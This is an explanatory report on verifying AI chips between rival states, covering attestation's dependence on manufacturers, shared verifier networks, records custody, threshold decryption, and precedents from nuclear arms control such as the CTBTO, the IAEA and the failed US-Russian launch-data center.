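Even if every landmark is honest, timing alone can't prove where a device is. Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved in 2009 that no protocol can securely verify location against several colluding devices if location is the only credential. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) explains that this holds even if the attackers can't solve the hard mathematical problems that ordinary cryptography depends on.

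The attack is easiest to picture on a straight line, with a landmark at each end and the claimed location in the middle. One accomplice waits between the middle and each landmark. Each copies the message from the nearer landmark, forwards it to the other accomplice, and works out the reply once it has both messages. Because each accomplice is closer to its landmark than the claimed location is, its reply can arrive exactly when a reply from a device in the middle would.

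Researchers hoped that quantum messages would prevent this attack, because nobody can copy quantum information perfectly. Attackers can still break any such scheme in principle, but *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) notes that the known general attacks require them to share an impractical amount of entanglement (a quantum link) beforehand. Today's AI chips don't send quantum messages, so quantum schemes can't help a near-term system.

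The 2009 result doesn't apply to chip timing because the check also relies on the chip's signature, which accomplices can't produce without its key. Anyone who copies the key can defeat the timing checks, no matter who runs the servers, so Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue for checking location remotely.

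## Does adding verifiers help if one company controls the chip's keys?

Adding verifiers helps against a dishonest verifier but not against a dishonest manufacturer. If one node hides a failed check, the others can expose it. But if Nvidia certifies a chip that doesn't exist, every node will pass it, because they all check signatures against the same Nvidia root certificate.

The problem is worse for China than for the United States. American officials checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese data center rely on a company that answers to American courts and has no obvious reason to help China cheat. Chinese officials would have to rely on the same company to check chips in an American data center, and the US government might order it to deceive them. There is no evidence that Nvidia has ever done this, but Chinese officials would still want to know what the company could do and whether their own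 node would detect it.

### Four things every node takes from the manufacturer

Every node needs device certificates, reference values and revocation notices from the manufacturer, which also signs the chips' firmware. The examples below are inferences from how attestation works, not known incidents.

Verifiers use device certificates to identify which keys belong to genuine chips. Suppose the United States declares a data center with 20,000 GPUs and secretly moves 5,000 of them elsewhere. Nvidia could generate 5,000 new keys, certify them under the missing chips' identities, and load them onto an ordinary server in the declared data center. That server would answer every challenge with a valid signature and the expected measurements. It would also pass the timing checks, because it would be at the declared location.

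*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together produce valid attestations for a fake device, which could then join a network, perhaps without detection. Nothing in the protocol prevents this. A node that had stored the original certificates would detect if they were replaced. If the chips had been fake from the start, only someone counting the hardware in the racks would find out.

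Someone who stole the right key could do much the same without the manufacturer's help. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which some AMD processors derive their signing keys. They could then forge reports claiming any firmware version. AMD patched the flaw they exploited.

A verifier accepts firmware if its hash matches a reference value. If Nvidia published reference values for firmware with a hidden function, chips running it would pass at every node. The nodes couldn't detect the function from the hash, which changes with every update and doesn't reveal what the code does. Nvidia could also send different values to different nodes, or stop sending them to the Chinese nodes, which then couldn't check new firmware.

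Verifiers stop accepting a certificate once it is revoked. If Nvidia learned that someone had stolen a key and didn't revoke its certificate, the nodes wouldn't detect the theft. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of 10,000 working chips in China, and every honest node would start failing them. The nodes would detect so many failures at once, but couldn't determine whether Nvidia had a good reason for the revocations.

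Firmware signing is the most powerful of the four because it determines what code a chip will run. Signed firmware could slow a chip down on command, or report the measurements of a harmless version while running a different one. Baker and colleagues note that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might hide itself. To catch it, inspectors might have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first startup code.

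*Double Blind Evals* (2026) offers a reason to worry less. The lowest layers of code in AMD and Intel processors are closed, so users have to trust the vendor. But this code is the same for every user, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim.

That is a good answer for someone worried about a cloud company. It also makes tampering riskier for a manufacturer, since any researcher who bought a chip might find the flaw. But a manufacturer could put the same hidden function on every chip and have it do nothing until it received a particular signal. The paper's guarantee is for users who trust that the cloud provider and the manufacturer have too little incentive to collude, and a rival state can't assume that.

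### An independent verifier that asks Nvidia

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, shows how a separate verifier can add very little independence. By default, its signed result for a GPU repeats the verdict of Nvidia's service, NRAS. Intel checks the certificate behind Nvidia's signature before signing, so Intel's signature confirms that the verdict came from Nvidia, but not that it is right.

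Nvidia can also affect whether Intel's service works. If Nvidia replies slowly, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel strongly recommends that customers supply an Nvidia access key, because without one Nvidia doesn't guarantee its service and may limit their requests. Nvidia could presumably shut out a customer by cancelling that key.

Open-source software doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In Nvidia's setup guide for Trustee, an open-source verifier, customers configure it to send GPU evidence to NRAS. A network might have one node that uses Intel's service, another that runs Trustee set up this way and a third that calls Nvidia directly. If NRAS wrongly passed a chip, all three nodes would pass it.

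A rival state should at least check the measurements on its own computers, using the software described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* or Intel's local option. Its node would then detect errors in NRAS's evaluation of the evidence and could keep working through some outages, but it would still depend on Nvidia's reference values and revocation notices.

### What more verifiers can fix

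A simple calculation shows who gains most from extra nodes. Let *q* be the chance that the manufacturer is cheating, and *v* the chance that enough nodes are dishonest to pass a bad chip. If a cheating manufacturer can always get a bad chip through, the chance of a false pass is:

*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*

Extra nodes reduce *v* but do not change *q*. Suppose each node independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest. Then *v* falls from 10% with one node to about 0.9% with five nodes and a quorum of three.

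Suppose an American official puts the chance that Nvidia is cheating at 1%. Going from one node to five cuts their estimate of a false pass from about 11% to 2%. If a Chinese official puts the chance at 50%, their estimate falls only from 55% to just over 50%. These numbers are invented, and they assume the nodes are independent, which nodes belonging to one government wouldn't be. But no number of nodes can bring *P* below *q*, so extra verifiers lower the estimate most for people who already trust the manufacturer.

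| What goes wrong | Do extra nodes help? |
|---|---|
| A node hides a failed check | Yes, if the others receive the same evidence |
| A node reports a false verdict | Yes, because the others can repeat the calculation |
| A node stops answering | Yes, if enough others remain to reach a quorum |
| The manufacturer sends nodes different reference values | Yes, if the nodes compare them |
| The manufacturer stops serving the network | Only while the nodes' stored copies last |
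| The manufacturer revokes good chips | They would notice, but couldn't show that it was unjustified |
| The manufacturer certifies fake chips | No, because the signatures are valid |
| Approved firmware has a hidden function | No, because the measurements match |

### Copying and logging what Nvidia publishes

The easiest remedy is to keep a public record of everything the manufacturer approves. According to the IETF's wiki, Nvidia's reference files come with a hash and the date of the last update. Each state could copy every file and enter its hash in the network's witnessed log, and the nodes could refuse any file whose hash isn't in the log. Nvidia then couldn't send different values to different nodes without someone noticing.

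A similar log could cover device certificates. If Nvidia had to log each certificate before the chip left the factory, the nodes would detect a second certificate for the same chip. They would also detect a mismatch if Nvidia logged 120,000 certificates in a year but sold only 100,000 chips. The servers would cost little, but the log would reveal Nvidia's production figures, which the company might not want to publish.

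Revocation notices are harder to copy because they expire. The software in Nvidia's *OCSP Client* keeps a stored answer only until the next update time listed in it. Customers also need an agreement with Nvidia to keep copies on their own premises, and the US government could presumably block such an agreement with a Chinese agency.

The nodes could agree to accept an expired "good" answer for another 30 days. This would prevent a sudden cut-off, but a thief could use a stolen key for up to 30 days longer.

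A log also can't show what approved firmware does. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce reference values together by simulating a compliant startup on protected hardware. The two sides would then not need to trust the manufacturer's values, but both would have to trust that hardware, and they would still have to inspect the firmware for hidden functions.

Another partial remedy is to identify a GPU without using the manufacturer's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* does this by measuring small differences in the timing of a GPU's memory. A server posing as 5,000 GPUs would have to imitate 5,000 different timing patterns. A state that controlled the server might be able to record the real patterns and replay them, so this test could support a physical count but not replace one.

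### Open designs and joint signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding hardware that all sides can inspect. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and sign claims about what the chip was doing. Both processors would sit in a sealed enclosure that would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The design would be open source, whereas Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's system is harder for outsiders to check thoroughly because it is proprietary and lacks public specifications.

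The states would also need to know that the factory had built the published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest having observers in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of the devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is:

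1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors check one in 1,000 devices at random, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance for a batch of 100. They would also have to recognize the alteration.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the states can't agree on one design, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. The duplication might, for example, raise overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

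Locking down chips seems a poor choice for rivals, because either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An alarm followed by an inspection would be safer.

The most useful part of the proposal for a verifier network is joint approval of firmware. In the basic version, updates work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds the public keys of several states, called approvers, into each guarantee processor.
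2. The processor accepts new firmware only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the device locks if its owner hasn't installed another.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new firmware, a majority of them can extend the life of the current version.

Nvidia could not then change the guarantee processor's firmware alone, even if the US government ordered it to. A hidden function would have to get past Chinese reviewers as well.

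The drawback is slower repairs. If Nvidia found a serious flaw, China could take two months to review the fix, or refuse to sign it to win a concession elsewhere. Reviewers would also learn about the flaw before most chips were fixed, and their government could exploit it. The majority extension would keep the chips running, but on the flawed firmware. Slow repairs are probably still better for a rival than secret changes, as long as the approved firmware is small and rarely needs changing.

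Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security and sophisticated checking methods could take several years to develop. Replacing chips already in use would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding separate devices to existing servers would avoid much of that expense.

### Checking from outside the chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that the field should give much lower priority to building complex processors that two rival states can both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build chips that rivals can both trust for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious change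 in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya would instead watch the cables:

1. The inspecting party installs network taps on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into hashes and send only the hashes out.
2. The data center's owner keeps the original traffic and recomputes the hashes, to check that the taps are sending nothing else.
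3. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data center.
4. At least three separate systems rerun the work and check it against the rules. The owner trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. The verdict leaves the building only if the systems agree. A disagreement triggers an investigation.

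Instead of trusting each other's computers, the two sides only have to trust simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

Random checks can work even in a very large data center. If 0.1% of its records are false and each check reliably exposes a false one, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

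Nvidia's certificates and firmware signatures don't matter much in this system, because nobody relies on what the chip reports about itself. But the taps provide different information from attestation. They show what a group of servers computed, not which chips are inside or where missing chips have gone. Inspectors in the building could count the chips, but neither the inspectors nor the taps would detect a secret data center elsewhere.

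Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. These are design targets, and parts of the system don't exist yet, including a hard-wired version of the filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The plan also requires cameras or guards, radio sensors and strict control over who enters. Each state would have to accept a rival's equipment inside its most valuable data centers.

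Disagreements between the computers would also be hard to interpret. If the states treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every mismatch, a cheater could blame faulty equipment. The inspecting party's computer could also leak information one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

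The two proposals differ on whether rivals can ever trust a shared processor. The nuclear record supports Cankaya's position for complex chips, though a guarantee processor could be much simpler than a GPU. For an agreement that had to start soon, outside devices and inspectors look more realistic than new chips. Attestation would still help between visits by making it easy to notice that chips had stopped responding.

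### More than one root of trust

A network that covers Chinese as well as American chips must accept several roots of trust, because Huawei's chips don't carry Nvidia's keys. Even American chips need more than one root. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes AMD's own hierarchy, in which a root key signs a key for each family of processors, and that key signs the certificates of individual chips. Each node would need a separate set of roots, reference values and revocation notices for every manufacturer. Huawei would have to publish enough information for foreign nodes to check its chips.

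The software is easier than agreeing on whom to trust. *TrustMee* runs a separate checking program for each type of hardware, so a faulty program for one type doesn't affect the verdicts on the others. But it doesn't settle who decides which programs' signers to trust, which the United States and China would have to negotiate. If Washington rejected Huawei's root, no Huawei chip could pass, but if it accepted the root, Beijing could order Huawei to do anything that Washington could order Nvidia to do.

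A common verdict would then be more credible for some chips than for others. Suppose a data center in Beijing has 6,000 Nvidia chips and 4,000 Huawei chips, and all of them pass. American officials would have good reason to believe the result for the Nvidia chips but much less for the Huawei chips, which China would use if it wanted to hide something.

Chinese officials would be in a weaker position because an American data center would probably contain only American-designed chips, so every passing result would depend on a company that the US government could compel. Accepting Huawei's root would let the network check more of China's computing power, but it would not give China better evidence about American data centers.

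The network should therefore report results separately for each manufacturer, so that each state can decide how much weight to give them. A single total, such as "10,000 chips passed", would not show officials how many of those results depended on each manufacturer's keys.

Inspectors could also certify the chips. After watching each chip sign a challenge during a visit, they could sign a certificate for its key. If the network required both the manufacturer's certificate and the inspectors', neither Nvidia nor Huawei could pass off nonexistent chips as real after the visit. Inspectors might need weeks to do this for 10,000 chips, and they still couldn't tell whether the manufacturer had kept copies of the keys.

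## Who would hold the records, and who could read them?

Nobody has settled who would hold the records of a shared chip-checking system, but arms control offers four models. All the parties could receive equal copies, or two inspectorates could take data from the same instruments. The inspected state could keep its own records and release them later, or it could hand over a sealed declaration and open it piece by piece. Governments have tried the first three in nuclear monitoring, while the fourth is still only a proposal. None of these cases involved AI chips, so applying them to chips is an inference.

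### What the records would reveal

A single attestation reveals very little, but a year of attestations from every chip in a country would show a rival where the data centers are, how many chips each holds, how fast the fleet is growing, and which firmware every machine runs.

An attacker would probably want the firmware versions first. If a researcher published a flaw in one version, anyone with the records could list every data center still running it within a day. Records of chip movements could also reveal activities unrelated to the agreement. If 4,000 chips disappeared from a commercial site near Shanghai and responded a month later from a site beside a naval base, American analysts would learn of a military project.

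China would have another reason to worry. Each reply identifies the chip, so if a smuggled GPU turned up in a declared Chinese data center, BIS could look it up in the manufacturer's sales records and find the first buyer. Proving compliance with an AI agreement would therefore help the United States shut down China's suppliers.

States believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that companies have a similar fear about their competitors.

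Some of this information quickly becomes less useful to attackers. Once an owner installs new firmware, a list of the old versions is nearly harmless, but a data center's location is useful to a missile planner for as long as the building stands. Delaying the release of records by six months would therefore protect the owner much better against hacking than against a missile strike.

The owner also has a reason to want the records kept. If the United States wrongly accused a Chinese company of diverting 500 chips, the chips' signed replies would be the company's best defence.

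| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Who can read them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common archive | An international center, with copies for all | Every party | Exposes each state to all the others |
| Two inspectorates | Both inspectorates | Both inspectorates | A faulty shared instrument misleads both |
| Later release | The inspected state | Only that state, until it releases them | The state can refuse |
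| Cryptographic escrow | The inspected state; others hold a fingerprint of the records | Others, one part at a time | The state can refuse to open the rest |

### Equal copies for everyone

The closest thing to a common archive is in Vienna, at the organization that monitors for violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how its data reach governments:

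1. More than 300 monitoring facilities around the world record shock waves, underwater and airborne sound, and radioactive particles. They send the data to Vienna with digital signatures and timestamps.
2. Software works out which signals came from the same event and issues lists of events after one, four and six hours.
3. Analysts review the lists and publish a corrected bulletin within two days.
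4. Every member state can get both the raw data and the analysis, and can study them at its own national data center.
5. Each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

A chip network in which each state reached its own verdict could divide the work the same way. The center would keep the archive and offer an analysis, which no government would have to accept.

Equal copies of the data do not always settle a dispute, as a case in 2026 showed. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February a US State Department official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and that a Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless". CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But its system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500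 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Other countries could therefore check Washington's claim that something had happened, but they couldn't tell whether it was a bomb. The treaty provides ways to investigate such claims, but states can't use them until nine more countries ratify it. A chip archive would also need inspections, because a record of missing replies would not show why the chips had stopped replying.

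A host country can also keep data out of the archive. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) describes how some of Russia's seven radiation stations stopped transmitting after an explosion at a missile test site in August 2019 raised fears of a radiation release. Michael Schöppner, a scientist who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that four or five stations had gone offline. He said the shutdown could be deliberate, because those stations were the ones that air from the accident site would reach. Two of them later resumed transmitting. Other states could see that data was missing but had no way to make Russia explain why.

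States that receive the same data also differ in their ability to use it. Since 2022, the CTBTO has run a program that provides training and equipment to countries without enough expertise. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake takes a seismologist. Chip records would be easier to check, because verifying a signature takes an ordinary computer and a few lines of code.

The comparison is weakest on secrecy. A country that hosts a seismic station loses little by sharing the readings with more than 180 others, because they reveal little about the country itself. Chip records describe the host's own assets, so if every party to an AI agreement received all the evidence, a small state with poor computer security could leak the location of every declared data center.

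The test-ban treaty has a useful principle for limiting this. Under the text published by CTBTO, the organization must verify in the least intrusive way that works and may request only the data it needs. Under a similar rule, a chip archive might hold hashes and verdicts for everyone, and request the underlying evidence only when a state disputed a result.

### Two inspectorates with the same instruments

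Two inspectorates can share instruments without sending copies of the data to anyone else. The IAEA does this with Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the European Union, and with ABACC, an agency that Brazil and Argentina created in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

In Europe, the two inspectorates used to duplicate much of each other's work. In 1992 they agreed to share more equipment and divide some tasks. Both can review the images from a shared surveillance camera and compare them with the plant's accounts. ABACC and the IAEA have a similar arrangement under a four-party agreement with Brazil and Argentina. The two agencies coordinate their visits and use common equipment, but each has to reach its own conclusions. ABACC also sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so neither country has to rely on the other's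 self-inspection.

For chips, the equivalent might be one collection device in each data center that sends every signed reply to both a joint US-Chinese agency and an international one. Only those two bodies would hold full records. The host would have to admit one foreign device instead of two, and far fewer people could read the data than with a common archive.

These cases show that an organization can use another's instrument and still reach its own conclusions, but the organizations involved were not enemies. Brazil and Argentina had competed in nuclear technology, but they spent several years building trust before they created ABACC. The United States and China would start with much less trust. Each would want to test the collection device for itself. The chips' signatures would help, because a tampered device could drop replies but could not forge them.

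A state may still want to keep secrets under joint inspection. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect the design. The two sides eventually agreed on a limited view. A data center owner could make the same argument about how it connects its chips.

### Records that stay with the inspected state

Leaving the records with the inspected state was tried in Iran's nuclear program, and it went badly. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. To avoid a complete break, it agreed with the IAEA that some of the agency's cameras and other devices would keep recording for up to three months. Iran would store the recordings without showing them to the IAEA. It said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and delete them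 otherwise.

The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed in June 2021 without an agreement on sanctions. That month an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. One of the four IAEA cameras there was destroyed, and when Iran showed inspectors the remains, the part that stored the recordings was missing. In September Iran let the IAEA service its cameras and replace their memory cards, but the cards stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized Iran, Iran had 27 cameras removed.

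The IAEA did not get the recordings. It later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made and could not restore this knowledge. The joint seals could show whether anyone had opened the memory cards, but gave the IAEA no way to make Iran release them.

Iran was unusual in openly tying the recordings to sanctions, but any state that held its own chip records would have the same leverage. If China promised to release a year of attestations at the end of the year, it could demand new concessions in December.

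A gap in the records would do less damage with chips than with centrifuges in one way, because a new round of challenges could show within hours which chips were still present and what firmware they were running. The IAEA could not query centrifuges this way. But the new replies would not show what the chips had done during the gap. If 3,000 chips had spent six months in a secret data center and then returned, only the missing records could have revealed it.

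### A sealed declaration

Cryptography can at least stop a state from rewriting the records it keeps. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes that a state commit to a full declaration at the start of negotiations and reveal it in stages. In the paper's hypothetical case, the United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea fears that the list would be used for targeting if the talks failed.

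The scheme works like this:

1. North Korea writes an entry for each site, with its location, type and contents.
2. It adds a secret random number to each entry and hashes the result. Without the random number, American analysts could hash likely entries until one matched.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs into one top hash, as in an append-only log, and makes only that hash public. This commits it to every entry.
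4. Before an inspection, it reveals one entry and the few other hashes needed to connect that entry to the top hash.
5. The inspectors confirm that the entry was in the original declaration, and then visit the site to see whether it is true.

The top hash is so short that a diplomat could carry it to the talks on a piece of paper.

The scheme can also expose a site that the declaration left out. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or a little over a mile. That gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, each with its own entry. About 100 to 200 entries would contain a site, and the rest would record that nothing is there. If American satellites found a suspicious building, the United States could send its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared the building. If it hadn't, inspectors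 would go there; otherwise, an inspection could wait. The tree of hashes is 18 levels deep, so the proof would need only 18 other hashes, and it would reveal nothing about any other site.

A state could make the same kind of declaration about its data centers and put the chips' identities and firmware in a second layer that it would reveal only before a visit. Suppose China declared 200 data centers and 10 of the entries were false. If inspectors opened 30 entries at random and visited those sites, they would have about an 81% chance of picking at least one false entry, while the other 170 entries would stay secret.

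This works only if China doesn't choose which entries to open. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the inspected state may prefer to start with its least sensitive sites, but say random selection would give inspectors more confidence. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to select which missile silos a state must show to be empty. The states could also generate the numbers together, as they would a joint nonce.

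Chips would be harder to track than missiles. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would stop moving its weapons between sites and that satellites could watch for movement. A van can carry dozens of GPUs without attracting attention, so a state might move the same chips from one inspection to the next. Inspectors could counter this by challenging chips at many sites at once, if they had landmark servers near those sites.

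The larger weakness is that the top hash contains none of the data. The state keeps the full declaration and can refuse to open it, just as Iran refused to hand over its recordings. This form of escrow would have prevented Iran from editing the recordings, but not from withholding them.

### Three keys out of five

To prevent a state from withholding its records, the other parties need copies they can open without its consent, though no party should be able to open them alone. Threshold decryption meets both requirements. The data center encrypts each record with a public key and sends copies to everyone. The matching private key exists only as separate shares, one for each holder. With five shares and a threshold of three, only a group of three or more holders can open a record.

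The usual way to split a key is one that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key *s* is the starting value of a curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

where *a* and *b* are random numbers. The five holders receive *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5). Three points are enough to fix a curve of this shape, and so to find *s*. Through any two points there is a curve for every possible value of *s*, so two holders learn nothing.

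For example, if *s* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three holders can recover the key:

*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7

Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so two holders cannot narrow down the answer.

If the holders recovered *s* itself, whoever saw it could open every record. In threshold decryption they never do. Each encrypted record comes with its own number *C*, and unlocking the record takes *C* raised to the power *s*. Each holder raises *C* to the power of its own share and publishes the result, *P*. The first three holders then combine their results:

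*C*ˢ = *P*₁³ × *P*₃ ÷ *P*₂³

This repeats the previous calculation on the powers. It unlocks one record, and the next record needs three new contributions. The holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, so nobody ever has the whole key.

Suppose the United States and China hold two shares each and an international body holds the fifth. With a threshold of three, American officials and the international body could together open records from a Chinese data center over China's objections, but neither could do so alone. With a threshold of four, both states would have to agree, so China could refuse.

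The international body holds the deciding share, as it held the deciding vote when five nodes judged a chip, but corruption would be harder to detect here. Chinese officials could expose a false verdict by rechecking the evidence, whereas they might never find out if the United States secretly used the body's share to read China's records. The two states might therefore keep the fifth share in a device in a jointly guarded room instead, so that nobody could use it unobserved.

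Encrypting the archive also can't hide evidence from nodes that have already read it, and in a network where every node checks every chip's evidence as it arrives, the nodes have read all of it. To keep the evidence private, the data center would have to encrypt it before sending it, and the nodes would check only the records that they later opened. The parties could open a random 1% of records each month, and more if something looked wrong. A data center could send encrypted nonsense and hope that nobody opened it, but every record would carry the same risk of being opened.

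Even without decryption, the records can reveal roughly how many chips a data center has. If it sends 10,000 encrypted replies a day, it probably has about 10,000 chips. The owner could hide the number by adding dummy replies, provided that the record holders could recognize the dummies after decrypting them.

Threshold decryption is only part of shared custody. It prevents any one party from reading the records alone and, with a suitable threshold, prevents the owner from withholding them. The copies protect against deletion, and a witnessed log of the encrypted records would reveal any alteration. If three of the five shares were lost, nobody could decrypt the records again.

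### Evidence, verdicts or totals

The states could also reduce the risk by sharing less. They might exchange the chips' signed evidence, a verdict on each chip, or only a total for each data center or country.

| What a rival receives | Example | What it can recheck | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Each chip's signed reply | Signatures, certificates and measurements | Each chip's identity and firmware |
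| Verdicts | "Chip 4,817 passed at noon" | Only who signed the verdict | How many chips there are, and when they fail |
| Totals | "19,940 of 20,000 chips passed" | Nothing, without further cryptography | The size of the fleet and its failure rate |

A friendly government might be satisfied with totals, but a rival would have little reason to believe them because the inspected state could make them up.

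Commitments can let others partly check a total. In one common type, multiplying several commitments produces a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. If three data centers commit to having 8,000, 12,000 and 5,000 chips, anyone can multiply the three commitments, and the owner can open the product to show that the total is 25,000 without revealing the individual numbers. The owner could cheat by having a fourth data center commit to minus 5,000 chips, so the owner would also have to prove that every hidden number was positive.

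A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with such proofs so that a state could show it was within a treaty's limits while keeping details of its warheads confidential. The same method would also work for a limit on chips. The proof would not show that the hidden numbers matched the chips in the buildings, so inspectors would still have to open and check a sample.

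The rivals could also share totals through a neutral data center that both monitored. They would inspect a program, run it on the full evidence and let only the answer leave the center. Harack notes that a program can keep and transmit only what the job requires, whereas human inspectors remember what they see. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach on private data from more than one organization, using the protected modes of commercial chips. Harack doubts that those protections alone would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

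It seems best for rivals to exchange totals routinely, verdicts when a total looks wrong, and evidence for a random sample of chips and any chip in dispute. Each side would then reveal the most about the chips the other had reason to ask about.

### The US-Russian center that never opened

The United States and Russia once agreed to run a joint center that would have shared something close to verdicts. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin decided to exchange information on missile launches. Russia's early-warning system had gaps, and American officials worried that Russia might mistake a harmless launch for an attack. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

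The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the center an American head and a Russian head with equal powers. Each country would supply processed reports instead of raw sensor data, and would not say which satellite or radar had detected a launch. A report would give the type of missile, the time of launch to the minute, the direction to the nearest degree, and whether there was one missile or several. Neither country could pass the other's information to anyone else without written consent.

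In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, Steinbruner (2001) doubted that this would be enough. He argued that the two countries would get the most reassurance by sharing all their sensor data as it arrived and interpreting it with the same algorithms. Any filter or delay, in his view, would leave room for suspicion. The reports would not include margins of error, so Russian officers would have trouble comparing them with their own readings. They also wouldn't give the size of an attack, which a commander would most need to know.

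The Cato Institute raised a more basic objection, that Russian officers might not believe American data at all, and recommended helping Russia improve its own satellites. The same reasoning supports giving each state its own verifier.

In a successful trial, eighteen Russian officers spent almost four weeks at an air force base in Colorado, monitoring missile launches with American colleagues in case computers failed at the start of the year 2000. Both sides reportedly found it pleasant. The permanent center, however, ran into financial and legal trouble. The agreement had postponed the question of taxes and customs duties, and it prohibited construction until the two countries had agreed who would be liable for damage.

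They didn't agree in time. The new Bush administration put the project under review in 2001, and that June the building in Moscow stood empty. In late 2006 the two governments settled a similar tax and liability dispute over another project, which raised hopes for the center. But by then the United States was planning to put 10 missile interceptors in Poland. Two Russian officials said the center's fate now depended on that plan, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. They said Moscow would not want to risk revealing details of its early-warning system to a country building missile defenses nearby.

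*Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) reports that Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in June 2010 to keep working on sharing launch data, but that the center had still not been established 12 years after the first agreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the failure to disputes over liability and taxes. That explains the early delays better than the later ones, since the missile-defence dispute arose just as a solution to the liability and tax problem seemed close.

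A chip network would need answers to the same routine questions before anyone installed a server. If an American landmark server crossed the Chinese border, someone would have to pay the import duty, or China would have to waive it. If the server then caused a fault that stopped a data center for a day, the owner would want to know who would pay for the loss.

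## Can a national verifier be turned into a shared one later?

A national verifier can probably become a shared one later, but only if its first operator keeps the right records and the manufacturer doesn't tie the chips to a single verifier. A government could move the servers to a new owner within weeks, but it could not recreate four years of signed evidence that nobody kept or change a key burnt into half a million chips at the factory.

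Nobody seems to have published a plan for converting an AI chip verifier, so the ranking below is inferred from how attestation works. Two real handovers, one by Intel and one by the US government, partly test that ranking.

### Which choices are hard to reverse?

| Early choice | What it takes to change later | Effect on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Where the servers run | New machines | None |
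| Server software and acceptance policy | An update by the operator | None |
| Address that receives the evidence | New settings on every host computer | They report to the old address until their owners update |
| Message formats | Running old and new formats side by side, perhaps for years | They work once their owners update |
| Contracts and license conditions | Renegotiation, or a new regulation | The old terms apply until they expire |
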